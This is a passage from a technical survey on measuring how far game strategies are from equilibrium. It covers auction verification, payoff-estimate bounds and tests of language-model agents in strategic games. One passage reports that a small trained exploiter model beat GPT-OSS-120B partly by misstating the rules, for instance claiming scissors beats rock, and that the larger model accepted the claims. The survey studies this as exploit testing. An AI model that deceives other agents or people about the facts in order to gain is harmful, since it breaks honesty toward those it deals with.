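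Their algorithm also must be able to start from any point in the tree, which many simulators don't allow. In *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) build certificates just by playing the game repeatedly from the start. They estimate the probabilities of chance events from these playthroughs and widen the payoff bounds to allow for sampling error, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty. For a two-player game with one chance event with two outcomes, their formula widens the bounds in each direction by about 9% of the payoff range after 1,000 playthroughs and about 1% after 100,000.

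In mixed-motive games, this method certifies only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal can coordinate the players and no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium, so the certificate does not bound the Nash gap.

### Searching a grid of deviations

A bidder in an auction may be free to bid any amount, so an evaluator can't test every deviation. The evaluator can test a grid of bids instead, but then needs to limit how much better a bid between two grid points could be. This is possible if the expected payoff is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that changing the bid by x changes the payoff by at most Lx. If the grid points are w apart, every bid is within w/2 of one, so the best bid earns at most Lw/2 more than the best one tested. With L = 2 and w = 0.01, the search underestimates the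 best payoff by at most 0.01.

Without such a limit, the search can miss a large gain. Suppose a frozen buying agent accepts any price up to 0.40 but, because of a fault, also accepts prices between 0.902 and 0.908. A seller that currently charges 0.40 could gain 0.508 by raising its price to 0.908. A search over a grid with a spacing of 0.01 tests 0.90 and 0.91, both of which the buyer rejects, and finds no gain.

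Auction payoffs can jump, because raising a bid from just below a rival's to just above it can win the item. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, handle these jumps by averaging over many samples of the rivals' bids. The payoff jumps at a different bid in each sample, so moving to a nearby grid point crosses only a few of the jumps.

Their condition is called dispersion. Informally, a set of payoff functions is (w, k)-dispersed if no ball of radius w contains more than k of their jumps. Suppose there are N sampled functions, each Lipschitz between jumps, with payoffs in a range of width H. Moving to a grid point at distance w or less then changes the average payoff by at most

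$$Lw + \frac{k}{N} H.$$

With 10,000 samples, L = 1, H = 1, w = 0.001 and k = 60, this is 0.001 + 0.006 = 0.007. The evaluator must also add a margin for the difference between the sampled average and the true expected payoff. Pieroth and Sandholm's bounds include both kinds of error.

Dispersion depends on the agents' strategies. Pieroth and Sandholm require bids to change neither too quickly nor too slowly as a bidder's private information changes, and the distribution of that information to have a bounded density. An agent that rounds its bids to whole dollars violates this condition because many of the jumps fall on exactly the same bids.

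When the bidders' information is independent, the guarantee limits what any bidder can gain, whatever its own information. When their information is related, as when two companies have surveyed the same oil field, a bidder's own estimate also reveals something about its rivals' bids. The evaluator then groups samples in which the bidder has similar information, and the error includes a term for how much the rivals' information differs within a group. More samples don't remove this term unless the groups also become narrower. This guarantee is weaker because it limits the bidder's gain only on average over its own information.

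The method covers several auction formats, including ones where agents bid on combinations of items. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of amounts in a bid. A spacing of 0.001 gives 1,001 possible bids when each bid contains one amount, and about a billion when it contains three.

Strategies for auctions and contests with several stages are harder to verify, because a small change in the first stage can alter what everyone does later. Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, used reinforcement learning to find strategies for sequential auctions, elimination contests and price competition, then tested them with a verifier that combines a grid with simulated play. They prove that the verifier's error shrinks as the grid gets finer and the number of samples grows, if the strategies are Lipschitz continuous.

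That result does not give the size of the error for a particular grid, so at any finite resolution the measured gain could be below the true one. Pieroth and Sandholm note that the multi-stage result also assumes continuous payoffs, so applying it to auctions means first smoothing the rules for who wins and what they pay. According to Pieroth and colleagues, verifying even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard in general when players have private information, so any efficient verifier has to rely on extra structure.

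### When the payoffs are estimates

An evaluator may know every strategy in a payoff table but have only estimates of the payoffs, for instance from a simulator. Suppose each estimate $\hat u$ is within τ of the true payoff, and σ is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. For any strategy t in the table,

$$u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) \;\le\; \hat u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) + \tau \;\le\; \hat u_i(\sigma) + \tau \;\le\; u_i(\sigma) + 2\tau.$$

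The middle step holds because nobody can gain by deviating in the estimated game. Each outer step allows for one error of at most τ. This error bound also holds for mixed strategies because their payoffs are averages of table entries. The profile is therefore a 2τ-Nash equilibrium of the true game. The true gap can be as large as 2τ. For example, suppose τ is 0.1 and two strategies truly earn 1.0 and 1.2, but both are estimated at 1.1. The player may then choose the worse one and miss a gain of 0.2, which is 2τ.

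The bound can be very loose because it depends on the worst estimate in the table. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies games between a network's attacker and its defender, where estimating each payoff takes many runs of a slow simulator. Its method simulates the pairs of strategies that matter most to the equilibrium and predicts the other payoffs with a learned model. Some predictions may be poor, which makes τ large even if those payoffs have little effect on the result.

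They prove tighter bounds by weighting each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy involved. Consider a defender facing three attacks, with the following largest errors in its estimated payoffs:

| Attack | Probability in the equilibrium | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 |

The 2τ bound is 1.0, which is useless if payoffs range from 0 to 1. The weighted error is at most 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014, so the weighted bound is 0.028. Errors for attack C don't affect the defender's gain because the attacker never uses that attack.

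The tightest version also takes account of the direction of each error. If D is the defender's true payoff matrix, $\hat D$ the estimated one, and p and q are the defender's and attacker's strategies, then the defender's gain satisfies

$$\delta_D \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j q_j \big(D_{ij} - \hat D_{ij}\big) \;+\; \sum_{i,j} p_i q_j \big(\hat D_{ij} - D_{ij}\big).$$

This bound can increase only if the evaluator underestimates a deviation's payoff or overestimates the current payoff. If the computed equilibrium is approximate, the evaluator adds the equilibrium's gap in the estimated game to the bound.

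Lanier and colleagues compared the bounds with the true gap in 240 runs on three games with 21 strategies per side. The 2τ bound overestimated the gap by a median factor of 11.4, compared with 2.3 for the version that accounts for direction. They write in their conclusion that the tighter bounds need no access to the true payoffs, but both figures come from formulas that use those payoffs, and an evaluator who knew them could calculate the gap directly.

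The paper also gives a certificate that does not require the true payoffs. It values deviations by assuming the maximum payoff for every pair of strategies the evaluator hasn't simulated, much as Zhang and Sandholm do for unexplored branches. The evaluator must have simulated every pair that can occur in the computed equilibrium, and must add a margin for simulation noise.

That margin can be large. With the experiments' noise level and four simulator runs per pair, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 0.48 at 95% confidence, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 400 runs per pair.

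The number of pairs the evaluator needs to simulate depends on how many strategies the equilibrium uses. If each player mixes two of its 21 strategies, the evaluator needs only 80 of the 441 pairs to compare the equilibrium with every deviation in the table. If each player mixes 12, as in the paper's version of Colonel Blotto, the evaluator needs 360.

None of these bounds covers strategies missing from the table. Suppose an evaluator of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma includes only cooperation in the table. The estimated game then has one strategy profile. If its payoffs are exact, τ and the bound are both zero, even though each player could gain 2 by defecting in the full game.

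Larger tables have the same limitation. In the paper's tests on two cybersecurity simulators, the tables had six and seven strategies per side, and the reported gaps cover only those strategies. Researchers often extend such tables by training new strategies against the current equilibrium until training yields no improvement, but this does not prove that no better strategy exists.

### Bounds from gradients

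In a payoff table, each player's expected payoff is linear in its own mixed strategy. The expected payoffs of its pure strategies against the other players' strategies are therefore enough to calculate the value of any deviation. These payoffs also form the gradient of the player's expected payoff with respect to its own probabilities.

Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, subtract the average of the list from each entry. The result is the projected gradient, $g_i$, which shows how the payoff changes when probability moves from one action to another. They prove in their Lemma 2 that

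$$\delta_i(\sigma) \le \sqrt{2} \, \lVert g_i \rVert.$$

A player's gain from a deviation is the dot product of the projected gradient and the change in the player's probabilities. This is at most the product of their lengths. Since two mixed strategies are at most √2 apart, the gain is at most √2 times the length of the projected gradient.

In the Chicken example where both drivers swerve with probability 0.6, swerving earns 2.20 and driving on earns 2.40. The projected gradient is (−0.10, 0.10), which gives an upper bound of 0.20 on the gain from deviating, compared with a true gain of 0.12.

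Lemma 3 combines the players' gradients into a single loss, with a positive weight $\eta_i$ for each player:

$$\mathcal{L}(\sigma) = \sum_i \eta_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2, \qquad \text{NashGap}(\sigma) \le \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\min_i \eta_i}} \, \sqrt{\mathcal{L}(\sigma)}.$$

With both weights set to 1, the loss in the Chicken example is 0.04 and the bound on the Nash gap is 0.40. This bound is looser than the one in Lemma 2, but the evaluator can estimate the loss without bias from random samples of play. Estimating NashConv in the same way gives values that are too high on average, because it takes the maximum of noisy payoffs. The new loss needs only squared gradients, and multiplying two independent estimates of a gradient gives an unbiased estimate of its square. For 20 players with ten actions each, one estimate uses 400 payoffs, while the full payoff table has 10²⁰ cells.

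The bounds work well only near interior equilibria, in which every player gives every action some probability. An interior strategy is a best response exactly when its projected gradient is zero. At a pure equilibrium, the projected gradient may be nonzero because it points towards an action that the player already chooses with probability 1. In Chicken, when Row swerves and Column drives on, each driver's projected gradient has entries of 0.5 and −0.5. Lemma 2 therefore gives a bound of 1 for each driver, although neither can gain by changing strategy.

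Gemp and colleagues make all equilibria interior by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards players for choosing more randomly. An equilibrium of the modified game is generally an approximate equilibrium of the original. If the bonus is λ times the entropy, a player with m actions can gain up to λ ln m by changing strategy in the original game, because it may have given up that much payoff to earn the bonus. With λ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.07 for two actions and 0.23 for ten.

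The lemmas also require each player's payoff to be concave in its own strategy, as a linear payoff is. A payoff may not be concave in the parameters of a neural network or the action probabilities of a forgetful agent. The forgetful agent in the earlier example earns 3 for choosing A twice, 2 for choosing B twice and 0 otherwise. If it chooses A with probability 0.4 each time, it earns 1.2 on average and the gradient of its expected payoff is zero. It would earn 3 by always choosing A, so its deviation gain is 1.8.

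### Imitation error as a proxy

Developers who train agents on recordings of experts may not have access to the payoffs or the environment, but they can measure how closely the agents copy the experts. If the experts are in equilibrium, a small imitation error may be evidence of a small gap, and Bergerault and colleagues examine when it is.

Discounted frequencies describe behaviour by the share of time that play spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the experts visit every state and the learners match how often each combination of state and actions occurs, the learners must be using the experts' policies, so their gap is zero. Matching only how often each state occurs is not enough.

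They show this with a cooperative game that has three states and two actions per player. The experts always choose the first action, spend a third of their time in each state and earn an average of 2/3 per step, which adds up to (2/3)/(1 − γ) over the whole game. The learned policy has player 1 choose the first action and player 2 the second. This produces exactly the same state frequencies, but mismatched actions pay −1, so each player's total is −1/(1 − γ). Player 2 could restore the experts' payoff by switching to the first action, so

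$$\text{NashGap} \;\ge\; \frac{2/3}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;=\; \frac{5/3}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 16.7 out of a possible 20, even though the error in state frequencies is zero.

Matching both states and actions can also fail to make the gap small if the experts never visit some states. The paper adapts an example by Tang and colleagues (2024) to show that the gap can still be of order 1/(1 − γ).

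Two farmers have neighbouring fields. Farmer 1 earns 0.5 per step by staying on its own field. If it moved onto farmer 2's field, the expert playing farmer 2 would put up a fence, and farmer 1 would earn nothing from the next step on. The expert playing farmer 1 therefore never intrudes, and the recordings never show the fence. A learner that matches the recordings perfectly may not put up a fence, in which case an intruder would earn 1 per step from the next step on. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 5 and intruding against such a learner is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the gap is at least 4.5.

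Bergerault and colleagues also ask how small the gap can be for a given imitation error. They prove that computing this minimum is PPAD-hard, even for a two-player game with a known payoff table. This means no efficient method can compute it in general unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, but it doesn't rule out looser lower bounds.

An upper bound is possible if each expert's strategy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response whatever the others do. Let ε be the largest imitation error of any agent, measured by adding up the absolute differences between its action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the experts visit. With n agents,

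$$\text{NashGap} \le \frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof works because the best deviation is always to return to the expert's strategy. The evaluator therefore only has to bound how much imitation errors can change payoffs, and doesn't need recordings from every state. The farming example does not meet this condition, because staying is not a best response to a neighbour who never puts up a fence.

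Guaranteeing a small gap also requires very accurate imitation. For two agents and γ = 0.9, the bound is 400ε, so the error must be at most 0.0025 to guarantee a gap of at most 1. If the expert always chooses the same action in a given state, the learner can choose a different one only about once in 800 decisions.

For other games, the paper adds a term for how far a player's best responses can be from its expert strategy when the other players' strategies change slightly:

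$$\text{NashGap} \le \frac{2n\varepsilon + \delta(\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here δ(ε) is a distance between strategies, not a deviation gain, and it can be large even when the learners make no mistakes. In Chicken's mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time, but always driving on is an equally good response. The distance between these two strategies is 1, so in a single round with payoffs scaled to at most 1, the bound is at least 1 even for learners who copy the equilibrium exactly and so have a gap of zero. The paper suggests that an entropy bonus could make best responses change more smoothly, but the bound would then apply to the game with the bonus.

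## Measuring agents built on language models

To calculate a gap, an evaluator needs to know how likely each agent is to choose each action. An agent built on a language model reads a description of the game and writes a reply, rather than storing these probabilities in a table. If it reasons first, its choice depends on which of many possible lines of reasoning it writes. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the agent's strategy by giving the model the same prompt many times and counting how often it chooses each action.

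Asking the model to state its strategy takes less computation. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), models receive the payoffs of a zero-sum game and write out probabilities for both players, which are enough to calculate NashConv. This tests whether a model can solve the game, but the model may not play the strategy it states. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, read 28 replies in which two models reasoned about a simple game. In all 28, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly, then argued for picking one action instead of randomizing.

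### An experiment with matching pennies

Foster's game is a lopsided version of matching pennies. Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. The payoffs are multiples of a hypothetical prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, and k is 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

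In equilibrium, each player's mixed strategy makes the other indifferent between their two actions. Row therefore plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Raising k makes Top more tempting for Row but should change only how Column plays.

Foster tested three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Every decision began a new conversation. Each prompt had 12 versions, which varied the actions' letter labels and order. Foster collected 40 valid replies per version from each downloadable model and 10 from each commercial one. In a second condition, the models could request random numbers between 0 and 1 before choosing.

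Without this tool, all six models played Top at least 95% of the time when they reasoned and k was 8. With it, Haiku requested a number in 2,139 of 2,160 decisions and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 requested a number in only 7% of decisions when k was 4 or 8, and still nearly always played Top.

A separate task gave the models the probabilities and asked them only to choose actions with those probabilities. Without the random-number tool, they almost always picked the likelier action when the probabilities were unequal. With it, all six came close to the stated probabilities. Gemma 4 could therefore use random numbers, and its problem in the game was that it rarely requested them.

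### What an opponent could gain

To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt version into two halves, then used the first half to find the opponent's better action and the second to score it. This avoids the selection bias described earlier. The table shows the opponent's average gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives bounds for an opponent that knows the model's exact probabilities.

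| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Fully informed opponent, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) | 0.0 to 15.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) | 0.0 to 9.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) | 0.0 to 18.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) | 0.0 to 14.3 |
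| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) | 8.7 to 18.8 |

Haiku's result with the tool is negative because the actions chosen on the first half did slightly worse on the second half than equilibrium play did. The interval includes zero, but a fully informed opponent might still gain up to 14.3%.

Splitting the data also makes the commercial models look harder to exploit, because it leaves only five replies per prompt version for choosing the opponent's action. If k is 2 and a model plays Top 60% of the time, an opponent that knew this would gain 6.7%. An opponent that relies on five replies picks the right action only 68% of the time and gains 2.4% on average. With 20 replies, as for the downloadable models, it picks the right action about 81% of the time and gains 4.2% on average.

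The results also differ widely between games, which the averages don't show. Without the tool, Nemotron as Column played Left 47% of the time when k was 8, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium. A Row player who always chose Top would earn about 4.3 against it, more than twice the equilibrium payoff of 1.875. Gemini never played Left in that game, but the most Row could earn against it was 2, which is 7% more than in equilibrium.

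With the tool, Nemotron's choice frequencies were off by 5 percentage points on average and Gemma 4's by 19, but the opponent's estimated gain was higher against Nemotron. Most of that gain came from the game with k = 8, where Nemotron as Column still played Left 31% of the time.

Foster's percentages measure the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff rather than its current payoff, so they are not deviation gains. Suppose Haiku without the tool played both roles with k = 8, choosing Top 95% of the time as Row and Left 16.7% of the time as Column. Column would earn 1.80 but could earn 1.95 by always playing Right, so its deviation gain would be 0.15. Foster's method compares 1.95 with the equilibrium payoff of 1.5, which gives a gain of 30%. Row's deviation gain would be about 0.02, so NashConv would be about 0.17.

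Foster defined this analysis after reading the replies, so it is best treated as exploratory. The game is also one of conflict, since with k = 2 the payoffs always add up to 3, and even with larger k, no outcome is better for both players than another. The experiment shows how to measure what an opponent can gain from a language model, but it doesn't show how these models behave in mixed-motive games.

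### What must stay fixed

A gap needs a fixed strategy, but the same language model can produce very different ones when its prompt or settings change, as Foster's data show:

| What changed | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the actions | Gemma 4 as Row, no reasoning, k = 4, $100 prize | Top 100% of the time when listed first, 0% when listed second |
| Reasoning | Gemma 4 as Row, k = 4 | Top 56% of the time without reasoning, nearly 100% with it |
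| Size of the prize | Gemma 4 as Column, no reasoning, k = 8 | Left 21%, 40% and 25% of the time for $10, $100 and $1,000 |
| Sampling temperature | Qwen3.8, no reasoning, all games | Less common action 9% of the time at 0.25, 31% at 1.25 |
| Random-number tool | Claude Haiku 5.5 as Row, k = 4 | Top 99% of the time without it, 50% with it |
| Record of past choices | GPT-6 Luna, told to pick each action half the time | Named action 94% of the time without it, 55% with it |

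In the first row, Gemma 4 played Top exactly half the time on average across the 12 prompt versions, which is the equilibrium probability. An opponent that didn't know the order of the actions could gain nothing, but one that knew the order could predict every choice and earn 2 instead of 1.5. Foster's calculation chooses the opponent's best action separately for each prompt version, so it measures what an opponent could gain if it knew the prompt. Pooling the replies would measure what an opponent could gain without knowing the prompt.

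An agent can also choose actions at the right frequencies but in a predictable order. When models saw their earlier choices and had to pick each action half the time, five of the six came within about five percentage points of the target by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. If a model switched this often in the game with k = 2, an opponent that saw its last choice could earn between 1.8 and 1.99 instead of 1.5. For an agent that plays repeatedly, the evaluator therefore has to measure how its choices depend on the conversation so far. The evaluator also needs to reset any memory the agent carries between games or include it in the strategy.

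Even the limit on reply length affects the measurement. With a limit of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3.8 failed to finish 285 of 3,024 trial replies, nearly all of them when k was 4 or 8. Foster doubled the limit. If the unfinished replies had been discarded, the results would have covered only the strategy the model follows when it reasons briefly enough to finish.

An evaluator who reports a gap for a language model should therefore give:

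- the model version, full prompt, reasoning setting, sampling settings and length limit;
- the available tools, the conversation history and any stored memory;
- the number of replies and what happened to invalid ones;
- the payoffs, and what the opponent could see or say.

Commercial providers do not disclose their models' weights or all of their sampling settings, so evaluators should also record when they ran the test.

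### Messages and a trained exploiter

If agents can talk, a deviation can include any possible message. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) writes out the deviation gain for language-model agents and describes the set of possible utterances as combinatorial and open-ended. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages. An evaluator can't list them all, but can train an exploiter to search for messages that work.

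Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did this in a mixed-motive game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals total more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their proposals. Their combined payoff is highest when they are honest about their hands and give all the coins to the player who values them more.

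The exploiter, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at low reasoning effort. After roughly 50 training steps, the smaller model began to outscore the larger one. It sometimes did so by misstating the rules, claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. An evaluator who tested only greedier proposals would have missed this strategy.

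Each of the three training runs took about 56 hours on one H100 GPU. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar result and cost about $300 in access fees. Piche and colleagues show the results as training curves and give no number for the final gain. The curves also don't show what GPT-OSS-120B would earn against a copy of itself, which is the baseline for measuring a deviation gain.

However, their tests of other agents give enough information to bound one. They trained "cooperators" to maximize the two players' total reward and "defectors" to maximize their own, then paired them. The average rewards per round were:

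| Pairing | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |

If one of two cooperators switches to the defector's strategy, it gains only 0.7 while the other loses 32.4. A better deviation might exist, but none can average more than 55, which is what a player would get by taking all ten coins in every round, since the coins are together worth 100 in half the rounds and 10 in the other half. The deviation gain is therefore between about 0.7 and 5.1, and the upper bound holds whatever messages the players send. As in the earlier Chicken example, a small gain for one player goes with a large loss for the other, but here the evidence comes from trained language models.

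But if both players always ask for all ten coins, the gap is zero, because asking for fewer would only reduce a player's share. The gap is also zero for mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's choices affect the other player's interests. New exploiters trained against these agents learned to cooperate instead of taking advantage of them. The exploiters may have missed a profitable deviation, and Piche and colleagues describe their evidence as empirical rather than a worst-case guarantee. Two of the eight training runs for the Advantage Alignment agents ended in greedy play.

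### Other measures of missed gains

Several studies of language models measure something close to a deviation gain. *GTBench* (2024) used regret to judge how near models were to equilibrium. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated by staying silent more often than CodeLlama-34b-Instruct, so it had higher regret and ranked lower.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used simple statistical models to read a language model's beliefs, such as its estimate of an opponent's strategy, from its internal activity. They found that acting optimally on those beliefs would improve payoffs in about 95% of games. Missed gains are therefore common, but this percentage does not show how large they are.

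*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) counts missed equilibria in a bargaining game where two players assign disks to one another. If they disagree about a disk, each loses 20% of its value. If both players claim a disk worth 10, either can gain 2 by giving way. If each assigns it to the other, either can gain 12 by claiming it. Each outcome counts as one missed equilibrium, despite the difference in deviation gain. The study therefore also reports the payoff lost over 100 rounds. On that measure, GPT-OSS-120B performed about as well as a cooperative player.

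Another approach treats the choice of model as the strategy. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) calculates equilibria of a game in which players choose among 13 language models to bargain, negotiate or persuade for them. A gap in such a game measures what a player could gain by switching to another model on the list. It leaves out gains from a new prompt or from a model trained to exploit the others.

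### How mixed-motive benchmarks score agents

Benchmarks for mixed-motive games often measure cooperation or social skill instead. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 games, ranging from one-shot dilemmas to games with hidden roles. They give three kinds of score:

- The behaviour score uses statistics such as payoffs, cooperation rates and retaliation rates.
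- The reasoning score comes from another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which rates the explanations for each decision.
- The communication score is based on labels that a language model assigns to each message.

None of these is a deviation gain, because the method scores recorded games and does not search for a better strategy against fixed opponents. A good behaviour score is therefore not evidence that a model is hard to exploit. GPT-OSS-120B had average behaviour scores between 77.5 and 87.0 across the benchmark's four levels, but it lost out to Piche and colleagues' small exploiter, although the games and possibly the settings were different.

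In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) evaluated agents from a 2024 contest in text-based simulations of haggling, labour disputes and other social situations. Contestants designed their agents without knowing the final scenarios or the other players' strategies. The score is the share of all agents in a scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. The organizers first ranked the agents with Elo ratings, which are based on relative results, then had the top five play with one another.

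In the contest's "visitor" scenarios, a submitted agent joins a majority that follows another strategy. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent form the majority and a few outsiders join them. Resident scenarios resemble an exploiter test when the outsiders are uncooperative, but the designers chose the outsiders' strategies in advance instead of training the outsiders to exploit the agent. The score measures cooperation, not the outsiders' payoffs.

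In a resident scenario with one outsider, an evaluator could subtract what another copy of the submitted agent earns in the same role from the outsider's payoff. The difference would be a lower bound on the deviation gain.

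## Small gaps far from equilibrium and mistakes that play never reaches

A small gap, even when calculated correctly, means only that no player could gain much by deviating alone. The players may still behave very differently from any equilibrium, and one of them may make a serious mistake if another does something unexpected.

### Almost an equilibrium, but not near one

Suppose two players repeat the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times without discounting. Both use grim trigger: they cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every remaining round. Each earns 100 × 3 = 300. The best deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when no rounds remain for punishment. This earns 99 × 3 + 5 = 302, so the deviation gain is 2 in total, or 0.02 per round. Defecting one round earlier earns 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, the same as never defecting.

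Yet in every exact Nash equilibrium of this game, both players defect in all 100 rounds. Suppose instead that some equilibrium included cooperation, and take the last round in which a player might cooperate. In every later round, both players defect and earn 1. The player who might cooperate would earn at least 1 more in that round by defecting. If it kept defecting afterwards, it would still earn at least 1 per round whatever the other player did, so punishment couldn't cancel the gain and the profile is not an equilibrium.

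Lengthening the game shrinks the gap per round without bringing the players closer to equilibrium. With 1,000 rounds, the gain is 0.002 per round, but the only equilibrium outcome is still constant defection.

The gap also doesn't measure how long cooperation lasts. Suppose the players plan to cooperate through round k and defect afterward, and they punish any earlier defection. Each can gain 2 by defecting in round k, whether k is 1 or 100. If both follow the plan, each earns 102 when k is 1 and 300 when k is 100.

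This example simplifies a result in Radner (1980), *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*. Radner studied firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and settle for getting close to their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If the industry is short-lived and has many firms, all the approximate equilibria are close to the competitive outcome.

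Whether cooperation survives in the 100-round game depends on whether the players act on small gains. If they ignore a gain of 2 out of 300, they may cooperate to the end. If they take turns switching to exact best responses, cooperation ends one round earlier each time, and after 101 switches both players always defect, even though no single switch gains a player more than 3.

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) distinguishes between almost satisfying the equilibrium condition and being near an equilibrium. Nash's existence proof uses a function that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would earn it more, and the equilibria are the strategy profiles that this function leaves unchanged. At an ε-Nash equilibrium with small ε, the function changes the profile only slightly, but the nearest equilibrium may be far away.

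A strategy can have a small gap and still be far from equilibrium, even in a game with a single decision. Suppose a player chooses between payoffs of 1.00 and 0.99. Always choosing 0.99 gives a gap of only 0.01, although in equilibrium the player never chooses it.

In a game given by a payoff table, the gap is small whenever every player's probabilities are close enough to an equilibrium, because small changes in probabilities cause only small changes in expected payoffs.

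With three or more players, a profile can be far from equilibrium even when its gap is extremely small. Etessami and Yannakakis construct four-player games with a unique equilibrium, in which player 1 very rarely chooses either of two actions, but chooses one twice as often as the other. Player 4 earns 1 if it correctly guesses which of the two player 1 will choose, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium it must always guess the likelier action, but guessing the other barely lowers its expected payoff because player 1 hardly ever chooses either. The construction makes these probabilities tiny by repeatedly squaring 1/2. After ten squarings, always guessing the less likely action gives a gap below 10⁻³⁰⁸, even though player 4 never chooses its equilibrium action.

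This can't happen to the same extent with two players. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for any two-player game and any distance, a small enough gap guarantees that the profile is within that distance of an equilibrium. The number of digits needed to write the required gap grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description, but the gap may still have to be exponentially small. In the example with payoffs of 1.00 and 0.99, the gap must be at most 0.001 to guarantee that the player chooses the worse option no more than 10% of the time.

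Getting near an equilibrium also appears to be harder than getting a small gap. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and checking one is easy. With three or more players, finding a profile near an exact equilibrium is complete for the approximation version of the class FIXP. FIXP problems involve finding fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.

Etessami and Yannakakis show that estimating even one equilibrium probability to within any constant below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether the square roots of some whole numbers add up to no more than another whole number. It has been an open question since the 1970s whether this problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. An efficient general test of whether a profile is near an equilibrium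 would settle the question. An evaluator with a complete payoff table can easily calculate the gap, but therefore has no known efficient way to measure the distance to the nearest equilibrium.

The same contrast appears in anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, as in the traffic models mentioned earlier. For a fixed ε and a fixed number of actions, earlier researchers found polynomial-time methods for computing an ε-Nash equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, Liu (2026) proves that with just three actions per player, finding a profile within a given distance of an exact equilibrium is complete for the approximation version of FIXP.

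### Rare but costly actions

A deviation gain is an average over the actions a player might choose, so a costly action adds little to it if the player rarely chooses that action. Let $\ell_i(t)$ be the cost of a pure strategy $t$, meaning how much less it earns than a best response. Then

$$\delta_i(\sigma) = \sum_t \sigma_i(t)\,\ell_i(t).$$

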